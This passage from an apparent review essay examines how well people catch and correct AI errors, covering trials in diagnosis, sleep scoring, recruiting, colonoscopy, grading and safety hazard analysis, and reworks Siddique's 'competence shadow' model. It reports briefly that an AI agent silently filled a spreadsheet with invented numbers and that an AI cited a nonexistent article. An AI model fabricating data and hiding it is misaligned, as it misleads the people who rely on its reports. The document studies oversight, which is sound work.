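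The models in Bean and colleagues' study chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a model could name any one of a list of relevant conditions but had to choose the exact course of action, out of five, that three doctors had agreed on. Even so, 56% accuracy leaves many errors to repair, and the invented reviewer with r = 0.40 and s = 0.05 would raise it to 71%. But the members of the public who used these models chose the correct course of action at most 44% of the time, about the same as the control group.

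### Sleep scoring, where the measure decides the result

In all of these trials, the researchers knew the right diagnosis or had agreed on how to grade an answer. In much expert work, the experts disagree about what is right, so the same review can look helpful or harmful depending on the standard. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found this with eight professional sleep scorers. Sleep scorers mark arousals in overnight recordings. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that help to diagnose sleep apnoea and other disorders.

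The scorers first marked two recordings by hand, then revised their marks after seeing an AI's. The researchers compared the results with two standards. The clinical standard was the marks a single expert had made in routine practice. The AI had learned from marks of this kind, which gave it an advantage against this standard. The other standard was a consensus of nine experts (the eight scorers and the one behind the clinical standard). The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which is 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false) and reaches 1 if the scorer finds every arousal and marks nothing else.

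| Standard | Who scored | Found | Missed | False | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | AI alone | 130 | 30 | 80 | 0.70 |
| Clinical | Human-AI | 88 | 72 | 66 | 0.56 |
| Clinical | Human alone | 58 | 102 | 50 | 0.42 |
| Consensus | AI alone | 73 | 3 | 137 | 0.51 |
| Consensus | Human-AI | 64 | 12 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Consensus | Human alone | 53 | 23 | 61 | 0.57 |

By the clinical standard, the AI alone was clearly best, and people made its results worse. By the consensus standard, none of the differences in F1 were statistically significant. If a false arousal counts as much as a missed one, people working alone actually made the fewest errors by the consensus standard: 84, compared with 102 for people with the AI and 140 for the AI alone. (The human-alone averages for the consensus include the ninth expert. Without that expert, the eight scorers averaged 25 misses and 56 false arousals,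 which doesn't change the ranking.)

The table also lets us estimate how many of the AI's false and correct marks people left out. By the consensus standard, the AI marked 137 false arousals and the final versions contained only 90, so people left out at least 47 (34%) of the AI's false arousals. They also lost between 9 and 12 of the 73 arousals that the AI had found correctly, a spoil rate of 12% to 16%. The exact number is unknown because they may have found some of the three arousals that the AI missed. When the same marks are judged by the clinical standard, people left out at least 18% of the AI's false arousals and lost between 32% and 55% of its correct ones. A reviewer's repair and spoil rates therefore depend on whose scoring counts as correct, as well as on the reviewer's skill.

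The AI influenced the scorers, but they weren't very selective about its suggestions. Compared with their work by hand, they added far more marks than they deleted, and half of them deleted none even when the AI explained its suggestions. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers couldn't reliably tell the AI's correct marks from its incorrect ones, as judged by the consensus standard.

Doctors mostly don't use the individual marks, however. They use the number of arousals per hour of sleep, and in a total, a missed arousal and a false one cancel out. The clinical standard has 160 arousals in the two recordings. The AI marked 210, people alone averaged 108, and people with the AI averaged 154. This last average makes the scorers look more accurate than they were, because one marked 311 and most of the others marked too few. Even so, seven of the eight scorers with the AI came closer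 to 160 than the AI did, while only one of them had done so alone. A total that is right because errors cancel is enough to judge how severe a disorder is, but not to tell which breathing pauses woke the patient.

The scorers lost this advantage over the AI when they saw its marks from the start. Their counts were less accurate than the AI's alone, and they missed more arousals overall. Six of the eight still preferred starting with the AI's marks, which took about half as long. In sessions with explanations, for example, the median time was 36 minutes when they started with the AI's marks and 66 minutes when they made their own marks first and then checked them against the AI's. Checking their own work against the AI also seemed to make their counts more accurate than working alone, but with eight people the difference wasn't statistically significant.

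A different software setting could have made some of the same improvements as the reviewers. Kraft and colleagues had set the AI to mark doubtful arousals, expecting people to remove the false ones. A stricter threshold would have raised the AI's F1 score against the consensus standard from 0.51 to 0.59, slightly above the average for people with or without AI. Kraft and colleagues found that threshold using the test recordings, so the gain might be smaller on new patients. But changing the threshold takes no expert time, and testing the AI only on a setting meant for human review will make the reviewers look more necessary than they are.

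## How relying on AI changes what experts contribute

The formula for accuracy after review uses fixed repair and spoil rates, but working with AI can change both. Reviewers may look at different things, try less hard, or lose some of the skill they need to review well.

People over-rely on an AI when they accept wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject correct output. In a yes/no decision, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the rate of over-reliance is 1 − r and the rate of under-reliance is s. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a physician can reject a wrong one and choose another wrong one, so a low repair rate doesn't always mean over-reliance.

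How often people agree with the AI is a poor measure of either problem. Someone who accepts 95% of the answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time may have caught every error or none.

### From making to checking

People who hand a whole task to an AI spend much of their remaining time checking its work instead of doing the task themselves. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the screens and keystrokes of 48 freelancers doing 16 computer tasks, such as analysing attendance data or designing a logo, and divided each recording into steps. Freelancers who worked without AI matched each other's steps 84.0% of the time. Those who used AI for particular steps matched the unaided workers 76.8% of the time. Those who gave it the whole task matched them only 40.3% of the time, because they had switched to reviewing and debugging its output.

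Checking finished work is harder in one respect, because a reviewer has to look for mistakes, many of which someone building the spreadsheet by hand would catch while entering each number. When Wang and colleagues gave the same tasks to AI agents, one agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible made-up numbers without mentioning it. Those agents are now old, but any invented number would be just as hard to spot for a reviewer who sees only a tidy spreadsheet.

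Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those without it, and those who delegated the whole task worked 17.7% slower. The second figure is very weak evidence. Only about a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI, and a quarter of those delegated everything, so the figure is based on about three people. They also chose to delegate, and Wang and colleagues note that they tended to have less expertise, so they might have been slow without AI too.

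Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave twenty professionals at a large technology company the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a firm. The data didn't record who had left, as noted in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without human guidance, the agent built this measure from the same variables it then used to predict it. The resulting model appears more than 90% accurate but provides no information about who will leave.

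In a study by Ma and colleagues, the eight participants with the most data-science expertise more often explored the data, split the task into parts and steered the agent, while the twelve novices more often pasted in the whole assignment and skimmed the result. The researchers then asked everyone how their model worked. Those who understood their work best had completed 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Two designers had completed all of it but could not explain their model.

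However, the completed work was often worthless. Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had the circular one and didn't notice, including four experts. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, and the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. Expertise therefore seems to have helped only those who used it during the work.

The time limit probably exaggerates the conflict between understanding the work and finishing it. The company had given job applicants several days for this task, and someone with more time could do both. Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses because they studied only 20 people from one company. One such finding is that seven of the twelve novices were less involved in the work than they had said they would be, so managers who rely on staff to supervise AI may not learn much by asking them how closely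 they check its work.

### Effort with better and worse AI

Checking an AI's advice takes effort, and people have less reason to check when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua presents a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A worker can accept the AI's advice or spend an amount of effort, C, to find the right answer with certainty. The worker makes the effort only if the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than C.

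Suppose checking costs 10% of the value of a right decision. If the AI is right 85% of the time on every type of case, the worker checks everything and is always right. If the AI improves to 92%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the worker accepts all its answers and is right 92% of the time. The better AI lowers accuracy by eight points but saves the worker the effort of checking. In the full model, the AI is more certain about some cases than others, and the worker checks only the uncertain ones.

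Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. For each of 44 job applications, they judged only whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and had eight practice rounds with it. The table gives adjusted averages for the last 32 applications, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

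| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The experiment provides only weak evidence for the finding it became known for, that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI. Recruiters using the 75% accurate AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those using the 85% accurate AI, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was borderline on the measure that also counts how confident they were (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls).

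The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so there is little sign that they "fell asleep". The worse AI slowed recruiters down, perhaps because they disagreed with it more often and had to decide whether to trust its recommendation or their own judgment.

The larger problem in this experiment was that recruiters relied on the AI too little. Those given the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice. They were right 74% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 12% of its correct answers. Recruiters given the near-perfect AI rejected about 15% of its advice, even though they had read that it was right more than 99% of the time. More experienced recruiters gained less from the near-perfect AI than less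 experienced ones did (11 points versus 17).

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes the effort will find the right answer. But recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so extra effort had little chance of improving on an AI that was right 85% of the time. An employer wanting accurate judgements of mathematical ability would have done better to drop the recruiters than to give them a weaker AI. A weaker AI might make more sense where attentive people are much better than the AI, though a firm could then also ask them to work without it.

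Qi and Wang (2026) make the theory more precise in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* by modelling a worker who divides limited time between projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because the worker spends less time on each project and completes more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, they can cut their effort so far that a better AI lowers total output over some range. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. Lower accuracy on each case, as in Dell'Acqua's model, can therefore be reasonable if the worker handles more cases, but a hospital that fears one missed cancer more than a long waiting list would not accept that trade-off.

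Qi and Wang's work is theoretical and doesn't measure how often workers overrate AI. They do cite a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. People may also find it hard to judge where an AI is reliable. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group, AI help improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult.

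Some people reduce their checking deliberately. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, their available time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Skimming a low-stakes email is sensible and needn't involve misplaced trust. But some users didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One said it "snapped me out of it" when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

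### When AI drafts lead people to do more

The recruiters had to judge every application, so AI could only change how much effort they put into each one. When work is optional, people often don't do it, and AI can then increase what they contribute. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, tested this in a university machine learning course. Teaching assistants had to grade homework, but comments were optional and they rarely wrote any.

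Eleven assistants took part, and 88 students agreed to receive comments that might be AI-assisted. After an assistant graded an answer, software showed them a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini for a random half of the submissions. The assistants could use the draft, edit it or ignore it. They commented on about 32% of submissions with a draft and 22% of those without, a gain of 10.8 percentage points across 2,828 submissions.

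The assistants spent an average of 10.55 seconds more on each submission that came with a draft, whether or not they wrote a comment. Since the drafts raised the share of submissions that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points, each additional comment took about 98 seconds of extra work. That seems worthwhile for feedback that students would otherwise not have received.

The increase in comments did not reduce their quality. Students rated the two sets about equally useful. Three course experts compared 105 pairs without knowing which condition each comment came from. They preferred the comment from the draft condition in 65 pairs, the other comment in 4, and neither in 36. They favored the draft-condition comments mainly because they were more specific. These comparisons exclude submissions that received no comment, so they don't measure the largest benefit.

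AI can make optional work easier to start, but people still need a reason to keep doing it. The effect of the drafts lasted through the term, but the assistants used them less, in 60% of their comments on the first assignment and 34% on the last. They also wrote fewer comments in both conditions as the term went on. One assistant said they stopped reading the drafts when they just had to get the grading done.

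No students in the experiment received the drafts directly, so it shows that AI increased what the assistants did, but not that their editing improved the drafts. The students interviewed wanted a person to check the comments, though they generally couldn't tell which ones AI had helped write.

### How others judge an expert who consults AI

Experts may avoid asking an AI for useful help if they expect that asking will make them look incompetent. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how patients might view a technician who gets such help. They showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots and asked them to imagine being the patient. Depending on the video, at two points in the scan the technician consulted a reference book, he asked an AI to check the image, or an AI checked it automatically. In half the videos he made two mistakes and then corrected them,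 so the scan always succeeded.

People rated the technician's expertise at 4.61 on average when he used the book, 4.99 when he asked the AI, and 5.71 when the AI checked automatically. Only the rating for automatic checks was clearly higher than the others. The interval for the difference between asking the AI and using the book runs from 0.09 points lower to 0.86 points higher, so a large penalty for asking is unlikely here. In an earlier experiment on academic advising, with 157 people, the three ratings were close together, but the interval doesn't rule out a penalty of up to 0.69 points.

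Mistakes did more damage, lowering all eight ratings of the expert across the two experiments, including trust and willingness to use the same person again, even though the AI or the reference material had corrected the mistakes. Consulting an AI may therefore do little harm to an expert's reputation, while a system that points out mistakes in front of the patient may do more. This could make some experts resist automatic checks, although people rated the technician highest when these checks were used.

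All of the AI's advice in these experiments was correct, and the raters were members of the public with nothing at stake. Colleagues might judge an expert differently. Kim and colleagues didn't study whether experts avoid AI because of what others might think, so any effect on experts' willingness to use it is a guess.

### Detection rates after AI arrived

If people pay less attention or practise less while working with AI, they may do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which physicians look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A common measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

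Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

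| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that physicians who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite two earlier experiments that are consistent with this explanation. In one, physicians' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and in the other, physicians reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

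The third row of the table makes the decline harder to interpret. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises detection in colonoscopy by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the physicians should have found adenomas in roughly 36% of examinations with the AI on, but the rate was only 25.3%. Either they had become worse at finding adenomas even with the AI's help, or something else reduced detection both with and without it.

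Other factors could plausibly explain the decline in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the physicians may have hurried. The study has no data on how long the physicians spent looking, or on why over a third of the patients were examined. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also declined the most, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

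A comparison with centres that never got the software would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none. Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The physicians averaged almost 28 years' experience, and few people lose a skill that old in three months. A lapse in attention is more plausible and might be easier to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same physicians work for periods with and without AI.

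If regular use of AI makes physicians worse at working without it, a trial that compares their days with and without AI will overstate what AI adds. In the Polish data, AI seems to add 2.9 points by this comparison, even though the physicians found more before AI was introduced than they later did with it.

People new to a field face a different risk, since they may never acquire the skill. In Ma and colleagues' study, one designer spent the half-hour session asking the agent about concepts instead of having it do the work, completed none of the output, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards. Half an hour is too short to learn much data science by any method, so this is weak evidence about the effects of months of work with AI. A study of learning would have to give people AI for part of their training, then compare their unaided performance with that of people who had practised without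 AI for the same time.

### What reduces over-reliance

Making people more suspicious of AI in general reduces over-reliance but raises under-reliance. Suppose a warning leads reviewers to reject an extra 10% of the AI's answers in a yes/no task, whether right or wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, then in every 1,000 cases they catch 10 more errors but also reject 90 more right answers. A useful remedy has to help people reject the wrong answers specifically.

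Having people answer before they see the AI's output, so they can compare it with their own judgement, is a popular remedy for over-reliance but doesn't reliably prevent it. In the ALLIANCE trial, the physicians diagnosed each case before using the software and still relied on it too much. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's assessment first. People may hold on to a wrong answer once they have written it down, though a gap that small could also be due to chance.

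Answering first can also take much longer, as it did for Kraft and colleagues' sleep scorers, although their counts were more accurate that way. It adds little time if the person has to do the work anyway. Mahinpei and colleagues had the teaching assistants finish grading before any draft appeared, to stop them from adopting the AI's view. After seeing the draft, the teaching assistants said they would have lowered the grade on 3.9% of submissions, and several recalled drafts that caught errors they had missed. But grading came first in both conditions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that order reduced over-reliance.

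Software can also vary whether and when it shows the AI's advice. Kim and colleagues cite research in which this led people to rely on the AI more appropriately, but often made the task feel more complex and mentally demanding.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports that AI explanations have had mixed success in raising joint human-AI performance, which matches the pooled experiments. An explanation helps only if the reader can tell a good one from a bad one, and people who can do that may not need it. Adding feedback on the right answers looks more promising but still needs a randomised test.

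Asking the AI to check itself didn't replace expert judgement. Two participants in Ma and colleagues' study asked the agent to criticise or check its own output, and both completed the whole task without discovering that their model was circular.

In some cases it has worked better to show people how uncertain the AI is, depending on what they learn from it. Dell'Acqua told recruiters their AI's overall accuracy, and they followed the more accurate AIs more often, as they should. But an overall figure doesn't show which answers are wrong, so recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate had to guess which 15% of its answers to reject, and they rejected many right ones.

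Cabrera and colleagues' warnings were more specific because they appeared only on the types of item the AI usually got wrong. They made the AI's help worthwhile on two of the three tasks, took little time to read and gave people no reason to distrust the AI on other items. But a warning that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better way to judge the case.

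## Who works first: four arrangements in hazard analysis

Experiments on diagnosis and sleep scoring gave mixed results on whether people should work before or after the AI. The order may matter more in hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, done before anyone uses it. The result is a list of hazards, and the most dangerous error is to leave one out. An engineer who starts from an AI's list may judge every entry correctly and still not think of the missing one. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this influence of a first answer on later judgement, which can affect people even when they mean to think independently.

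### Two ways to analyse an emergency brake

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) compares four methods of hazard analysis using an automatic emergency brake as the example. The brake uses sensors to detect objects on the road, warns the driver of a possible collision and can brake without the driver. Researchers have since tested AI on several of these methods, including HAZOP and STPA.

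In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), an experienced team goes through a design part by part, using guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to ask how each part could deviate from what its designers intended. If the team applies "late" to the brake's obstacle signal, it might identify a dirty sensor as a cause and an injured pedestrian as a consequence. It then notes existing safeguards and recommends new ones. According to UK Ministry of Defence guidance, the chemical industry began to use the method widely after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people. A sample worksheet by Chambers (2025), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, has a row for a driverless factory vehicle that mistakes a reflective floor for open space.

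STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) starts from the losses to avoid, such as injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as insufficient braking. The analyst draws a diagram of which parts of the system control which others, then asks how each command could be unsafe. A brake command can be missing when the car needs it, come when there is no risk of collision, come too late, or last too long or not long enough. For each of these "unsafe control actions", the analyst looks for possible causes and writes a safety requirement.

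Both methods make the search more systematic, but neither can show that the list is complete. If the STPA diagram leaves out a command, nobody asks how that command could go wrong. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, adds that new kinds of failure often become known only through accidents, years after the design is final. Experts also disagree for good reasons, because the severity of a fault can depend on where it happens. A robot arm that moves unexpectedly is a small problem in a supervised factory cell but a serious one in the home of somebody with dementia.

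Repair and spoil rates cover only the entries already on the list. To judge a review of a hazard list, we also need the probability that the reviewer adds a real hazard the AI missed. Nobody can measure this directly on a new system, because nobody knows which hazards are missing. Researchers often compare the AI's list with one that experts made earlier, but the experts may have missed hazards too.

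### Early experiments with ChatGPT

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of using ChatGPT for STPA, with published human analyses of an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand as the standard. The study came out in a journal in 2025, but the model is now only of historical interest.

- **One instruction:** the experts asked for an STPA of the system and took whatever came back.
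- **Repeated instructions:** the experts prompted each step in turn, in five or six messages, without questioning the earlier answers.
- **Two-way exchange:** the experts sent about as many messages, but analysed each answer and used their own knowledge to write the next question.

With one instruction, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions in the published analyses but found some new ones. Repeated instructions and two-way exchange both identified all the published actions as well as new ones, and two-way exchange added the most. However, in their summary table, Qi and colleagues rate repeated instructions as identifying hazards only "partially", the same as one instruction, so it is unclear how good the results from repeated instructions were.

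Two-way exchange also took the most expert time, which the paper rates only as low, middle or high, so its better results may simply reflect more work by experts. Testing this would have required experts who spent the same time searching without ChatGPT. The study also did not randomly assign experts to the three arrangements, and it covered only two systems. The published brake analysis may have been easy to improve on, because it came from a comparison of methods (probably Sun and Li's) and left out the last two steps of STPA.

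Qi and colleagues also found that more detailed instructions can reduce the number of correct answers the AI gives. They asked ChatGPT about 38 commands in the electricity system, using three styles of prompt. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points over a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a more general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert (p = 0.04). For a first search, an engineer would probably prefer the general prompt's longer list, since it is easier to delete a false entry than to think of a missing one.

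Thomas (2024), an STPA specialist at MIT, recorded expert time in minutes and reached a much less favourable conclusion. *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* describes how Thomas gave ChatGPT the method's handbook and asked for the hazards of a communications satellite. ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a fault in the temperature control, whereas STPA requires dangerous states of the whole satellite, such as an unstable orbit. After 22 prompts and about two hours, the expert had two acceptable hazards. Reviewing the same portion of the work by a person learning STPA takes 10 to 20 minutes.

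Thomas used simple prompts and a model that is now old, so these times are a poor guide to current AI. But two-way exchange still depends on an expert who can recognise a wrong answer. Thomas warns that most of ChatGPT's wrong results would have looked reasonable to people without STPA training, and that these people are the most likely to want its help.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), the analysts decided what to examine and used ChatGPT only to answer questions. They asked 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could overheat the water. Of the replies, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained an error. The share of incorrect text rose from about 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. Qi and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity,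 but their simplest group contained only five commands.

### Newer tests, with and without experts

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested AI alone by giving GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of an industrial process and a standard prompt. Although the models' worksheets all scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

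At those rates, a reviewer has to reject between 1.7 and 4.3 invalid scenarios for every valid one. Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. About 7 to 13 of those would be valid if its rate was within the reported range. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as instructions to staff. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date.

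The more rows a tool generates, the longer they take to review. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that produces about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. At two minutes a row, a reviewer would need nearly seven hours to check them. Few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison, so Liang and Sin relied on experts' opinions of the output's quality.

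The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS compared a human-AI workflow with experts alone and with an off-the-shelf language model. In the workflow, the AI turns a short description of the system into requirements, an engineer corrects them, and the AI proposes hazards for review. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, the summary of a July 2026 talk, reports that the workflow's hazards were better than the off-the-shelf model's and took less expert effort to identify than in traditional workshops, but that the list was less complete than the one from experts alone.

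By that measure, there was no augmentation, although the saving in expert time could still be worthwhile. The workshops used more expert time, so the workflow might have matched them if the engineers had spent the time they saved looking for more hazards. The summary gives no figures and covers only one limited manufacturing case, so it is weak evidence of the gap's size.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 cases from industrial car projects. In every case, the fault was that the car applied drive force when it shouldn't. The models described what could happen and who was at risk. They then rated how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could avoid the harm. A car safety standard converts these three ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the safety requirements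 are.

The models were good at naming who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the harm would happen. They were also poor at assigning risk classes. The most accurate combination of model and prompt chose the right class in 53.3% of cases. On a score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, the best result was 0.261. A few simple rules with no language model scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations.

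Asking the models to write out their reasoning made some dangerous errors more common. Of the cases that experts had put in a class with special safety requirements, the models wrongly put 41.0% in the lowest class, which has none, up from 14.9% without written reasoning. An engineer reviewing these results should check the lowest class first.

Missing information may explain some of the apparent errors. In one example, Wu and colleagues fault a model for describing a straight road when the expert had described a downhill one, but the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope. If the model received only that text, it lacked a detail that an engineer who knew the road could have supplied. The study didn't test people working with the models, so it can't show how much such help would add.

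Software can prevent some omissions without a reviewer. The STPA tool in Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The AI has to fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

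The AI can't skip an entry, but it also chooses which controllers and commands to list, and any it leaves out get no entries. An engineer could check that short list before the tool creates the entries, which would take far less time than reviewing up to 183 results and could prevent a group of omissions. Tetteh and colleagues did not compare the tool's results with those of human analysts, so nobody knows how many hazards it misses.

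### The competence shadow

None of these studies changed only who worked first and kept everything else the same. Siddique approaches the question with a mathematical model instead. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking by an AI's list, so that the engineer overlooks much of what the AI overlooked. The model has four mechanisms, and for each one Siddique assumes how much of the engineer's ability to find new hazards remains:

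- **Framing (0.8):** the AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of.
- **Attention (0.3):** the engineer spends 70% of the effort checking the AI's entries, which leaves 30% for finding new ones.
- **Confidence (0.7):** the engineer doubts hazards that the AI didn't list, and keeps only 70% of them.
- **Time (0.6):** managers see how fast the AI is and cut the time for the analysis by 40%.

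Multiplying these four factors leaves about 10% of the engineer's ability (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008). An engineer who would find 85% of all hazards working alone therefore finds less than 9% of those the AI missed. Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these factors in safety engineering and calls for experiments to measure them.

The model then compares four arrangements by the share of real hazards on the final list. In the formulas below, h is the share an engineer finds alone (0.85), a is the share the AI finds alone (0.65), and k is the number of engineers.

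**AI first, then human review.** With x for the ability that remains, the score is

a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − xh)ᵏ]

For one reviewer, this is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85, or 0.68. The reviewer adds only three percentage points to what the AI found.

**Independent work, then merging.** The engineers and the AI make separate lists, and a lead analyst combines them. The score is

1 − ρm − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − a)

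Here ρ is the share of hazards on which everyone succeeds or fails together, and m is the probability that they all miss such a hazard. With ρ = 0.3, m = 0.4 and three engineers, the score is 0.88.

**AI for auxiliary tasks.** The AI formats documents and checks references to standards, while engineers do all the analysis. The score is

h × (1 − εδ)

The AI's work has a probability ε (0.03) of spilling over into the analysis, where it then affects a share δ (0.5) of the hazards. This gives a score of 0.84. The score can never exceed the engineer's own 0.85, so the only possible benefit is saved time.

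**Human first, then AI.** The engineer makes a list, and the AI looks for gaps in it. The score is

h + (1 − h) × c × (1 − v) × a

The engineer accepts a share c = 0.7 of the AI's new findings, and v = 0.3 measures how much the engineer's list narrows the AI's search. These values give 0.90, the highest result of the four arrangements.

Siddique concludes from these scores that how people use an AI determines whether it improves or worsens the analysis, regardless of the AI's ability. The formulas don't support such a strong conclusion.

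### Checking the numbers

The paper says that AI-first work matches the engineer working alone once the AI finds 74% of hazards. Its own condition gives a higher figure:

a ≥ h(1 − x) / (1 − xh) = 0.764 / 0.914 = 0.84

At 74%, AI-first work would score 0.76, well below the engineer's 0.85. The AI has to be almost as good as the engineer because the reviewer adds little.

The results therefore depend heavily on the AI's ability. If the AI finds 90% of hazards, AI-first work scores 0.909 and beats the single engineer, even with all four mechanisms at full strength. Human-first work scores 0.916, so the order then makes little difference. Siddique compares each arrangement only with the engineer alone, but the AI alone would score 0.90, so the reviewer in the AI-first arrangement would add less than 0.01.

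The score of 0.88 for independent work is for three engineers and an AI, while the 0.85 it is compared with is for one engineer. Nearly all the benefit comes from the extra engineers, since under the same formula three engineers score 0.878 without the AI and 0.879 with it. Adding the AI to one engineer raises the score from 0.775 to 0.843, a gain of nearly 0.07. These scores account for blind spots that everyone shares. The 0.85 does not, so it can't be compared directly with them.

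Siddique's formula for AI-first work also cuts the engineer's time by 40%. The formula for human-first work has no such cut, although the definition of that arrangement says that time pressure applies there too. With the same cut, h falls to 0.51 and human-first work scores 0.67, just below the 0.68 for AI-first work. With no cut in either arrangement, human-first work scores 0.90 and AI-first work scores 0.70. Working first therefore helps only if the engineer has enough time for a proper analysis.

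The formulas also leave out false alarms. A list of every imaginable accident would get a perfect score, although no team could act on it. If valid scenarios were as rare as in Lee and colleagues' HAZOP test, engineers would spend much of their time rejecting entries and would probably reject some real hazards by mistake. Siddique assumes that the reviewer in AI-first work never makes this mistake. If the reviewer deleted 5% of the real hazards the AI had found, the loss would be 3.25 points, slightly more than the 3 points that review adds.

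### Independence and order on equal terms

The comparison is fairer if every arrangement has one engineer, no cut in time and the same shared blind spots. The table applies Siddique's other assumptions under these conditions, first with the original AI and then with a better one.

| Arrangement | Siddique's score | Equal terms, AI finds 65% | Equal terms, AI finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
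| AI alone | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| AI first, then review | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Independent work, then merging | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| AI for auxiliary tasks | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Human first, then AI | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

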